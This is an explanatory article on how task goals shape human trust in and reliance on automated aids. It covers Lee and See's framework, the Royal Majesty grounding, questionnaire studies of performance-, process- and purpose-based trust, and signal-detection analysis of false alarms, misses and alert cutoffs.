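# How the purpose of a task shapes which properties of an automated aid people consider when they trust it

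## Trust, reliance and the purpose of a task

An automated aid is a system that informs, advises or acts for a person on a task, such as a smoke alarm, autopilot, satellite navigation system, film recommender or chatbot. Hardly any users can examine an aid completely, so they judge it by a few of its properties, such as how often it has been wrong, whether its reasoning makes sense, whether it treats people fairly, or whose interests it serves. Researchers in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines, have written about trust in automation since at least the 1970s. They often describe trust as relative to a goal. For example, a driver who has to arrive on time needs to know things about a navigation system that a driver looking for a scenic road can ignore.

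### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output or letting the aid act. Lee and See connect the two using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude (here, trust), the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (here, reliance) if circumstances allow.

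Circumstances often prevent people from using automation they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect whether the operator uses it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether people use automation, and add that its use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

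Gao and Lee put the part about self-confidence into a small mathematical model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) set out in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. Leaving out random noise, it has two steps:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n)

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

T(n) is trust on occasion n, B(n) is the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast trust catches up with belief. SC(n) is self-confidence, which follows an equation of the same form. P(n) is the preference for automation over manual control, and a positive value favours the automation. An operator with trust of 0.90 and self-confidence of 0.95 therefore works by hand, although the trust is high. The model also produces a lag. Suppose that trust stands at 0.90, self-confidence stays at 0.70 and s is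 0.2, and that the automation deteriorates so that belief in it drops to 0.40. Trust falls to 0.80, then 0.72, then about 0.66. The operator goes on preferring the automation for two more occasions, while already believing it to be the worse of the two options. (The numbers are invented.)

Trust questionnaires and records of use are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that measured trust and use generally rise together, but that the strength of the relationship varies widely.

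Another well-known definition comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what somebody else does. Because she expects the other party to do something that matters to her, the truster accepts this vulnerability whether or not she can supervise that party. This willingness is an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour than Lee and See's attitude. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) relates the two definitions through the example of a driver who says that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour, but stays on her usual road. She has the attitude without the willingness. The paper proposes that a person weighs her attitude towards the aid against "perceived risk", a term it uses broadly for every expected gain or loss that does not involve the aid, including what will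 happen on the usual road. The result of this weighing determines whether she is willing to be vulnerable to the aid.

Lee and See's usage is more useful for reading experiments because it separates what people think of an aid from what they decide to do with it. The choice of definition hardly matters for the role of the task. One definition mentions the individual's goals and the other an action important to the truster, so both include something the truster wants done. Lee and See conclude that trust does not come into play where a person does not depend on the other party for some function connected with those goals. A question such as "Do you trust this system?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the system is to be trusted for.

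### Misuse and disuse

Misuse is relying on an aid where it is not fit for the task, and disuse is rejecting it where it is. Parasuraman and Riley describe misuse as overreliance, and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, similarly describe disuse as under-use. Lee and See's wording is more exact. They say that in misuse people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" about the automation, which allows for reliance that becomes unwarranted without increasing. For example, a ship's officer who has followed an autopilot for years, and follows it in the same way when its position signal fails, relies on it no more than before, but that reliance is no longer warranted.

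Something close to this happened to the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes after departure, according to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1997), the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading with no correction for wind or current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes two signs the crew could have noticed: a series of chirps lasting one second in all, and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimates. The map display on the console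 kept showing the ship on its planned track while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the map without independently checking it. On the evening of June 10, the chief officer identified a radar target as the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes because it appeared about when and where he expected the buoy. Glare on the water prevented him from seeing it. Lookouts later reported a yellow light, high red lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did not act on any of these reports. He told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, and explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". At 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought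 it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours, but the NTSB's times imply that the ship had sailed without satellite positions for more than 30 hours.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation as one of the probable causes. The others were poor training by the cruise line, defects in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs available to him. The case is a clear instance of misuse, but excessive trust explains only part of it.

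As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. They take the case from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* and give no figures for the loss. Reviews of the book help explain the operators' reluctance. The operators had learned over years to judge pulp by checking it at first hand, and now had to judge it from a screen. A critical review, *I wouldn't bank on IT*, recounts a "crisis of trust" in which operators wondered what the symbols on the screen meant and what pressing a button really did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* describes two other groups. Some workers had come to depend on a machine that they did not trust, which is the opposite of the mismatch between trust and reliance in Wisniewski's driver. Others relied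 on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it showed up on their screens. Zuboff's research thus found both disuse and something very like misuse after the same kind of change in the work.

Lee and See link misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little when they discuss calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Wisniewski and colleagues show that this link can fail. A driver may have an accurate view of an outdated navigation system and still follow it when she should not, because she underrates her own ability to find the way.

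### What the purpose of a task includes

The purpose of a task is what the user needs the decision to achieve. It includes what counts as success, the consequences of each kind of error, who bears them, whether the user can check the answer, and whether the aid only advises or also acts.

Wisniewski and colleagues use a commute to show how the value of an outcome depends on the goal. Before an important meeting, arriving late is very bad and arriving early is very good. On the day before a long weekend, it matters little whether someone arrives early, on time or late. The road, traffic and navigation system can be identical on both days. In their model, the situation determines how probable each outcome is, and the goal determines how good or bad it is. An error rate concerns only probability, so users also need to consider their goal to judge how much to worry about errors.

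The Royal Majesty's voyage illustrates the remaining parts. The standard for success changed along the way, because the ship needed a more accurate position beside Nantucket's shoals than in the open ocean. The navigator testified that he would expect the GPS and Loran-C, an older land-based radio system, to agree to within half a mile or a mile near Bermuda and to within about 500 metres near the American coast. An unnecessary comparison with Loran-C meant only a walk to the chart room, but a missed failure could mean a grounding. The passengers shared the danger and had no say in how the officers navigated. Using a machine can also change who people think is responsible for a mistake. One worker in Zuboff's book said that when they did as the computer directed, "then the computer is responsible, not me".

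The officers could also check the answer by Loran-C, by the buoys and by asking the lookouts. When checking is easy, a user can get by with a less dependable aid, provided that she does check. The ship had a map that informed the officers and an autopilot that steered. An aid that only informs can do harm only if somebody follows its bad advice. The autopilot acted without waiting for anyone, so it mattered a great deal whether somebody would notice a failure in time to step in.

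People can easily confuse the purpose of a task with the purpose of the aid. Lee and See use "purpose" to mean the designer's purpose, which covers why someone built the automation and whether people are using it within that intent. They think trust rests on information about this purpose, about how well the aid performs and about the process by which it works. The purposes of the task and the aid diverged with the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver. Raytheon designed the receiver in the mid to late 1980s as a stand-alone device, when the satellite system was incomplete and navigators commonly used dead reckoning. If it lost the signal, it gave an estimated position labelled as an estimate, which is better than no position for a navigator standing in front of it. On the Royal Majesty, the receiver fed an autopilot. It worked as its designers intended, but the estimated position concealed the loss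 of the signal and so did not serve the task.

Purpose also differs from stakes, meaning how much a person stands to gain or lose overall. Suppose two drivers use the same navigation system. One will miss an expensive flight if she is late, and the other drives a tall lorry that will suffer equally expensive damage if it hits a low bridge. They have the same amount at stake, but she should care how well the system forecasts traffic, while he should care whether its maps include the height of bridges. Higher stakes would give both drivers more reason to examine the system closely, but would not determine which of its properties they should examine.

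### Three questions about a property

The lorry driver should care about bridge heights, but he may not say so in a survey, and in practice he may follow whichever route has the clearest display. These are separate matters that need different kinds of evidence. Which property should matter depends on the task, so someone who knows the consequences of errors and how the aid fails can assess it without consulting users. Researchers use surveys, interviews and rating scales to learn which property people say matters. To find out which property changes what people do, they have to observe behaviour, preferably in an experiment that varies one property and holds the rest fixed. Ratings cannot replace these observations. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a questionnaire can miss a small shift in perception that still changes a decision, and that people's words and actions often conflict.

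On the bridge of the Royal Majesty, the three answers appear to have differed. Whether the receiver still had a satellite signal should have mattered most that evening. The officers' testimony suggested to the NTSB that they thought the GPS superior to the other position instruments on board, and its accuracy over three and a half years gave them grounds for this belief. The NTSB judged that the detailed and convincing map guided their decisions, and that they were in effect "sailing the map display". This is one accident, reconstructed from the testimony of officers whose own conduct was under investigation. The NTSB inferred the map's influence partly from general research on how conspicuous cues bias diagnosis, and it had no similar watch without the map for comparison.

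## Three kinds of information about an aid: what it does, how it works and why it was built

The officers of the Royal Majesty knew from long experience what their GPS receiver did, but that experience could not show them how it would work without satellites or what use its makers had intended. Lee and Moray distinguished these three kinds of information in a 1992 study of trust in the controls of a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee and See later developed the scheme into a general account of what trust in automation is based on.

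### Performance, process and purpose

Performance information describes what an aid does and has done, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has been. For the receiver, this includes its record of accurate positions. Process information describes how the aid operates and whether its method suits the situation. For the receiver, this includes its switch to dead reckoning when it lost the signal. Purpose information describes why the aid was built, and so whether its designers intended a given use. For the receiver, this includes Raytheon's plan for a stand-alone device.

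Research on trust between people has a similar scheme. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman reduced the grounds for trusting a person to ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability means skill in some domain, integrity means keeping to principles the truster accepts, and benevolence means having motives in line with the truster's. Lee and See match ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose.

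Ability corresponds closely to performance. Integrity matches process more loosely, because an algorithm takes the place of a person's principles. Benevolence is the hardest to match with purpose, because automation has no intentions. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to a machine that talks. Purpose information still covers both whether people are using the aid as its designers intended and whether those designers meant the user well. These can differ. For example, a shop's recommender may do exactly what the shop intended, which is to sell whatever has the highest margin, regardless of what suits the customer. Fike et al. match the terms differently for AI systems, pairing integrity with a system's perceived legitimacy or institutional backing, so the correspondence is partly a matter of choice.

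### Inferring one kind from another

People rarely have all three kinds of information, so they infer what is missing. An operator who has watched a controller hold a temperature steady for a month may conclude that its algorithm is sound, and then guess from the algorithm what sort of plant the designers had in mind. She can also reason from the designers' intentions to the likely method, and from the method to the results to expect. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences conflict with each other or with what a person observes. They give an example from management, where it is especially damaging when managers' actions don't match the intentions they convey. An inference can also be wrong even when it agrees with everything a person has seen, as the Royal Majesty's officers found.

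Researchers once expected the three kinds to matter in a fixed order. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) argued that trust in close relationships rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Muir proposed the same order for automation, but she and Moray (1996) found the reverse in an experiment, with faith important early on and predictability last. Participants had read a description of what the automation was for before they had any record to judge it by. Lee and See conclude that trust follows whatever information is available, and that the three kinds are levels of abstraction, not stages. An exploratory analysis in *Tracing the Development of Trust in Automation/Autonomy in a Multitasking Environment* (Sato, 2024) fits this view, in that the progression of trust varied with the characteristics of the agent.

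Lee and See also draw on research about people to argue that trust is fragile when it has only one basis. If an operator trusts a controller only because it has never failed, its first failure removes her only reason to trust it. If she also understands how it works, she may be able to tell that the failure came from one worn sensor and limit her doubts to that sensor. In some experiments with automation, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error did, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they had known about the fault in advance. These results suggest that understanding a fault protects trust, but they do not directly compare trust based on one kind of information with trust based on several.

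Zheng et al. (2023), in *When does competence matter?*, offer another reason why a single basis for trust may not be enough, again from trust between people. Researchers usually treat competence and character as adding together, so that more of one makes up for a lack of the other. Zheng et al. argue that they multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody scores 0.9 out of 1 for competence and 0.1 for character. If trust is the average of the two, it is 0.5, and perfect competence would raise it to 0.55. If trust is the product, it is 0.09, and perfect competence would raise it only to 0.10. On the multiplicative view, an excellent performance record adds very little to trust in an aid if the user believes its makers are dishonest.

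Trust that doesn't change easily can outlast the conditions that justified it, so Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

### Why the goal decides which information is relevant

The claim that trust is relative to a goal can be set out as an argument in four steps:

1. Trust in an aid concerns whether it will help the truster achieve her goals.
2. Different goals require different things of an aid.
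3. Information supports trust to the extent that it bears on whether the aid meets those requirements.
4. The information that supports trust therefore differs from goal to goal.

The first step, that all trust involves a particular goal, is a conceptual claim taken directly from Lee and See's definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* covers the contrast between two-place trust, in which one party trusts another, and three-place trust, in which one party trusts another to do something. Philosophers who think two-place trust is basic will reject the claim. They may well be right about old friends, but it is hard to see what trusting a smoke alarm would mean apart from anything it is supposed to do.

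The claim that different goals have different requirements is about tasks, and an engineer could check it without asking users. The step about information is again conceptual, since it says what counts as a good reason for trust. The conclusion is therefore about which information *ought* to matter. Whether people look for that information is an empirical question, and the argument could be sound even if nobody did.

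There is some evidence that people often rely on other kinds of information. Lee and See cite an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on a "real world feel", which came from features such as a quick response, a street address and photographs of the organisation. In related work, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. Such features often have no obvious connection with what a system can do.

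*Reconceptualizing Trust* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, comes closer to testing the role of goals. Its best model predicted trust from a three-way interaction of goal importance, reliance and uncertainty, so the effect of each depended on the other two. This supports including goals in a theory of trust. However, goal importance is closer to the stakes of a task than to its purpose, so the result does not show that people need different information for different goals.

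### Sheridan's attributes

The engineer Thomas Sheridan was among the first to write about trust in automation, and he divides the subject more finely. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, lists seven attributes that researchers could in principle measure objectively. Five belong to the automation:

- statistical reliability, or lack of error;
- usefulness, or the ability to do what is most important, given the benefits and costs;
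- robustness, or the ability to handle variations of the task;
- understandability;
- explication of intent, which means telling the user what the automation will do next.

Of Sheridan's seven attributes, reliability and robustness fall under performance, and understandability and explication of intent fall under process. Usefulness already includes the user's goal. Familiarity with the automation and dependence on it describe the user. None of the seven covers why somebody built the aid or for whom. Sheridan comes near that subject in six further attributes, including care, fairness and loyalty, which he adapts from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of human morality.

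Sheridan says that which attribute matters most "totally depends on context". When a nuclear reactor has to shut down automatically, reliability is critical and almost everything else is irrelevant. A buyer may return a coffee maker because it is ugly, because she cannot work out the instructions or because it scalded her fingers. These are illustrations from a concept paper without data, and they only partly support the argument that the attributes people consider depend on their goal. Purpose explains the contrast between the reactor and the coffee maker, but not the differences among the buyers, who all wanted coffee and had different problems with the machine.

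The reactor example also shows that people can need one kind of property in an aid but have to judge it from another kind of information. Operators need the shutdown mechanism to be reliable, which is a matter of performance. But the mechanism hardly ever operates, so they will never see much of a record. They have to base their trust largely on its design and on tests, and much of that is process information.

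### The truster's own standards

Sheridan does not explain how a user gets from a property to a judgement. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe this process in their trustworthiness assessment model. They start with the truster's individual standards, which they liken to a list of requirements. Actual trustworthiness is how well the system meets these requirements for a particular task at a particular time. Nobody can observe this directly, so people judge it from cues, such as an accuracy figure in a manual, a colleague's opinion or a company's logo. Their judgement is the system's perceived trustworthiness.

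For the judgement to be accurate, relevant cues must be available, and the truster must detect them and give them the right weight. A cue is relevant if it indicates whether the system meets the requirements. A human-like appearance, for instance, often raises trust, but designers can give it to any system, so it may be unrelated to what the system can do.

The list of requirements also guides what information people look for. Someone who cares about privacy may read the terms of service, while someone who does not will click "accept". The four-step argument lacks this empirical claim that people look for what their goals require. Schlicker and colleagues propose it in a conceptual paper but do not test it. They also treat goals as just one source of standards, alongside culture, values, law and the alternatives a person has, so two people with the same task could look at different properties.

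In the model, unlike in ordinary usage, even *actual* trustworthiness depends on the person. Suppose two doctors each want a diagnostic system to do better than they would alone. A system with 85% accuracy might be trustworthy for a novice, while an expert might require 95%. Trustworthiness can also differ between two patients with the same standard. If both want a system to classify melanomas with 90% accuracy, and it reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it is trustworthy for the patient with light skin but not for the one with dark skin.

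Judging trustworthiness by each person's own standards helps in these examples, because an average accuracy would hide what each person needs to know. It misleads when a person's list of standards is poor. A man who checks his own moles with an app might require only that it be quick and free. By his list, any quick, free app is fully trustworthy, however many melanomas it misses. Schlicker and colleagues reply in part that standards are not arbitrary, since they refer to a common understanding of what makes systems trustworthy, and that people refine them as they learn. Even so, deciding which properties ought to matter requires a list based on the task and the consequences of error, because a person's own list shows only what that person looks for.

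### Measuring the three kinds of trust

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to find out whether people's trust divides into three kinds. Lee and Moray's participants rated their trust in the pasteurisation plant on a separate scale for each kind. Lee and See report that changes in the system's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, and that the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

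In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) used a questionnaire they had adapted from an older one by Madsen and Gregor, which had 25 items in five groups. Chancey's team took three of the groups and renamed "perceived reliability" performance-based trust, "perceived understandability" process-based trust and "faith" purpose-based trust. The adapted version has 13 statements about the aid, which people rate from 1 ("not descriptive") to 12 ("very descriptive").

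In their experiment, 88 participants carried out a flight task while also responding to a signalling system. Each participant used one system that was 90% reliable and one that was 60% reliable. The systems tended to give false alarms for some participants and to miss events for others. The researchers also assigned each person to a high-risk or a low-risk group. They then used mediation analysis to test whether the systems' errors affected participants' behaviour through their trust ratings. In the high-risk group only, purpose-based trust linked the false-alarm rate to compliance, and process-based trust linked it to reliance on silence.

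This result is odd for the scheme because a false-alarm rate is performance information, yet the purpose ratings were the ones that connected it with compliance. Participants may have reasoned from the alarm's errors to its method and then to its designers, much as Lee and See describe. In the dissertation behind the study, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, Chancey (2016) found a chain from performance through process to purpose, which fits that explanation. But the analyst chooses the order of such a chain, and the "faith" items may just have measured people's general confidence in the alarm.

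A laboratory at Old Dominion University has used the questionnaire in a series of experiments with a simple flight simulator from NASA. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square. At the same time, they watch four engine gauges with help from a warning system that is right 70% of the time. In the first experiment, by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), a harder tracking task lowered performance-based and process-based trust in the warning system but did not affect purpose-based trust.

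Participants in that experiment had little to lose by doing badly, so Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, varied risk as well as workload. Only performance-based trust changed reliably when people first encountered the warning system, but the laboratory's papers disagree about the direction of the change. According to the 2019 title, trust increases with workload under risk, whereas Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, summarise the same experiment as showing that workload harms performance-based trust when people perceive high risk. The finding that only this kind of trust changed is therefore more secure than any claim about the direction. A simple explanation for it is that newcomers can watch a warning system work but know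 little about its method or its designers' aims, so they have little reason to change their ratings of process and purpose.

The 2022 experiment is more relevant to the goal-relative argument because it changed people's goals. Forty students each completed two 20-minute blocks, one with easy tracking and one with hard tracking. In each block, the warning system gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false alarms. The researchers told one group to put tracking first and to beat their practice score by one standard deviation. They told the other group to treat the tasks equally, and allowed them to track one standard deviation worse than in practice. Hard tracking lowered performance-based trust only in the group that treated the tasks equally, which was the opposite of what Sato and colleagues had predicted.

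Ratings of "performance-based" trust changed even though the warning system was equally reliable throughout. Sato's team had suggested that busy people look at the warning system less and so have less information to judge it by. If so, the task affects trust partly by influencing where people look. This idea is worth investigating, but the evidence is limited because the experiment had only 40 students and a prediction failed. The experiment also did not test whether a change of priority makes people care about a different property.

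### Whether there are really three kinds

A sceptic can argue that the three kinds are products of the questionnaires. People tend to rate similar statements alike, so a statistical analysis will find the groups of similar statements that the researchers wrote. Answers to Chancey's items were also closely related across all three parts. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to different items rise and fall together, was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the three parts and 0.97 for the entire questionnaire.

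Jian and colleagues (2000) built a trust scale without starting from the theory. They asked people to describe trust and to compare words connected with it, then grouped the words by similarity. The resulting 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", fall into two groups, trust and distrust. Old Dominion researchers later pooled ratings on this scale and Chancey's from 129 students in four of the simulator experiments. The ratings supported Jian's two groups and Chancey's three, but the scales were only weakly related, largely because the distrust items predicted none of the three kinds of trust. Jian's trust items predicted all three, with small to medium effects. Researchers who base a hypothesis on Lee and See and test it with Jian's scale may therefore be measuring something else.

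Researchers can tell from a low score on Jian's trust scale that people distrust a system, but not whether they think it incompetent or dishonest. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people short descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly, and gave another 270 people descriptions of systems that acted with or without integrity. Better performance raised scores on the scale by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, and greater integrity raised them by 1.5 to 2.5. Both effects are very large, but the participants only read about the systems and did not use them.

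Research on trust between people has not settled on three categories either. Lee, Alarcon and Capiola (2022), in *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?*, describe two popular models of trustworthiness, one with three aspects and one with two, and note that data support both. The earlier works that Lee and See sorted into their scheme show the same uncertainty. Of the 14 works in their table, seven have something under each heading, while five have only competence and motives or values, with nothing under process. Lee and See also describe predictability as part of performance in their text but place it under process in the table.

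The distinction between performance, process and purpose classifies information, so it does not depend on how people fill in questionnaires. An error log shows what an aid does, a wiring diagram shows how it works, and a design brief explains why it was built. A researcher can give people one of these and withhold the others. In an experiment of this type, on a system operated by a law enforcement agency, people who received performance information tended to believe more strongly in the system's ability, while those who received process information tended to believe more strongly in both its ability and its integrity. The two kinds of information thus had different but overlapping effects, as one would expect if people infer one kind from another. This supports distinguishing the three kinds of information. It gives much less support to the idea that users have three separate kinds of trust,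 for which the evidence still consists mainly of ratings.

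## False alarms and misses: how the cost of each error decides which accuracy matters

An aid that watches for something, such as a tumour, an engine fault or an intruder, can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert when nothing is there, and a miss is a failure to alert when something is there. Performance information is often a single figure, such as the 70% reliability of the warning system in the Old Dominion experiments, which doesn't show which kind of error the aid makes. In the 2022 experiment on task priority, all of the warning system's errors were false alarms. A system that stayed silent during 12 of 40 engine faults would have had the same 70% reliability, but a pilot would have had to use it very differently.

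### Accuracy as several properties

Four rates describe such an aid more fully:

- sensitivity, the share of real events that the aid flags;
- specificity, the share of non-events on which it stays silent;
- positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true;
- negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct.

Engineers can measure sensitivity and specificity on cases whose true state they know. A user who hears an alert does not know the true state, so she needs the predictive values. Because these depend on how common the event is as well as on the aid, the same aid can have very different predictive values in two hospitals.

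Suppose that 100 people out of 10,000 have an illness, and that a clinic can choose between two aids. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Correct overall | 90% | 98.7% |
| Alerts that are true | 8.3% | 41.4% |
| Silences that are correct | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Aid B has much higher overall accuracy. However, an aid that never gave an alert would be correct for 99% of these people, which is more than either aid achieves, and it would miss every case. When a condition is rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how often an aid is right about healthy people.

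To choose between the aids, the clinic has to know how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the staff always follow the aid, A produces 20 fewer misses than B but 891 more false alarms. A is better if a miss is more than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm (891 ÷ 20). If an alert leads to a harmless repeat test and a miss leaves a cancer untreated, the ratio could easily be higher. With the same illness and the same aids, the ratio could be much lower if an alert leads straight to major surgery, and B would then be better.

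By the same arithmetic, the clinic should use neither aid and treat nobody if a miss is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and it should treat everybody if a miss is more than 891 times as bad. All the thresholds also change with the base rate. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, A becomes a better choice than B once a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm.

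### Where to put the cutoff

Aids like these usually work by measuring the strength of some evidence and giving an alert when it passes a cutoff. Ill and healthy people overlap on the evidence, so a lower cutoff catches more illness and also raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory, whose standard text is Green and Swets's book of 1966, gives the best place for the cutoff:

cutoff = (probability of no event ÷ probability of an event) × (cost of a false alarm + value of correct silence) ÷ (cost of a miss + value of a correct detection)

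The cutoff is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the event is present than if it is absent. The formula comes from comparing an alert with silence. If the event is present, an alert gains the user the value of a correct detection and avoids the cost of a miss. If the event is absent, an alert loses her the value of correct silence and adds the cost of a false alarm. An alert is worth giving when the odds of an event given the evidence, multiplied by the possible gain, exceed the possible loss. By Bayes' theorem, those odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and solving for the likelihood ratio gives the cutoff.

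In the example, the odds against illness are 99 to 1. If both errors matter equally, the aid should give an alert only when the evidence is 99 times likelier to come from an ill person than from a healthy one. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff drops to 1. (The "cost" of a miss here includes the lost value of a detection, and the cost of a false alarm includes the lost value of correct silence.)

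The theory keeps the choice of cutoff apart from the ability to tell events from non-events, which it measures by a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, and z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the aid does no better than chance. Researchers often call d′ "sensitivity" too, so it is easily confused with the hit rate. Aid A has a d′ of about 2.6 and aid B about 2.9, so B is slightly better at telling ill people from healthy ones. If B's makers lowered its cutoff until it gave as many false alarms as A, it would catch about 94 of the 100 cases, assuming, as is usual, that the scores of ill and healthy people follow normal curves with equal spread. For a clinic that fears misses, the problem with B is that its cutoff is too high. B's cutoff is ideal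 when a miss is about 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and A's is ideal when a miss is 99 times as bad.

A buyer who asks only how accurate an aid is won't learn how well it distinguishes cases that warrant an alert from cases that don't, or whose losses from false alarms and misses its makers considered when they set the cutoff for alerts. A developer can test how well the aid distinguishes cases in a laboratory, but the right cutoff depends on what the user will do after an alert.

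### Compliance and reliance on silence

The comparison of A with B assumed that users always follow the aid. A's users would find this hard, because 11 out of 12 alerts would be false. If they ignore alerts at random and act on fewer than about 78% of them, they catch fewer than 70 ill people. Aid B then catches more ill people with far fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice however the two errors are weighted.

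Designing an aid to avoid misses can therefore lead operators to ignore it. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, about naval operators who search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. A low cutoff reduces misses, any one of which can be catastrophic, but it also produces more false alerts. Threats are so rare that operators often inspect a whole dataset without encountering one, and checking one false alert after another can overload them until they disregard the aid. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect.

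Joachim Meyer separated two ways of depending on an alarm. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as there is no alert. "Reliance on silence" is a better name for the second, because it distinguishes it from reliance in general. A driver complies when she brakes at a collision warning, and relies on silence when she looks away from the road because no warning has sounded.

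Meyer argued that false alarms should reduce users' compliance with alerts, and that misses should reduce their reliance on silence. A sensible user follows alerts according to how often alerts are correct, and relaxes during silence according to how often silence is correct. Each response should therefore depend only on the predictive value of the alert or silence that prompts it.

The argument holds for predictive values, but less exactly for errors. If aid B missed 60 cases instead of 30 and still gave 99 false alarms, only 29% of its alerts would be true instead of 41%. Its users would have good reason to comply less, even though it gave no more false alarms. When an event is rare, false alarms barely affect how often silence is correct. With 990 false alarms instead of 99, B's silence would still be correct 99.7% of the time. So if false alarms make people stop relying on silence, the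 change in its accuracy is too small to justify that.

### Testing whether the two responses are independent

Dixon and Wickens (2006) had pilots fly a simulated drone past a series of waypoints and look for targets on the ground. The pilots also watched four gauges with an aid that sounded an alert when it detected a system failure. They handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures, which fits Meyer's argument. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance with alerts and reliance on silence were relatively independent.

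Their own follow-up was less favourable to that conclusion. In the 2006 technical report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which appeared in a journal in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reinterpreted the drone data as a sign that false alarms had affected both compliance and reliance. The earlier experiment had too little statistical power to settle the question, partly because pilots in such studies met only two or three errors of a given kind. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared aids that were 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. A high rate of false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks, which is the effect expected of misses and so another hint that false alarms affect both responses.

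In the follow-up, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic, because the safe range changed on every trial and participants had to combine a bar for thousands with a needle for hundreds. One group had no aid. The others heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Failures occurred on 40 of the 80 trials. The aid prone to false alarms caught all of them but also gave 32 false alarms. The aid prone to misses caught only 8 but gave no false alarms. Both were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

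With the aid prone to false alarms, 56% of alerts were correct and silence was always correct. These rates were reversed for the aid prone to misses, whose alerts were always correct and whose silences were correct 56% of the time. An ideal user of the aid prone to false alarms would not have looked at the gauge until she heard an alert.

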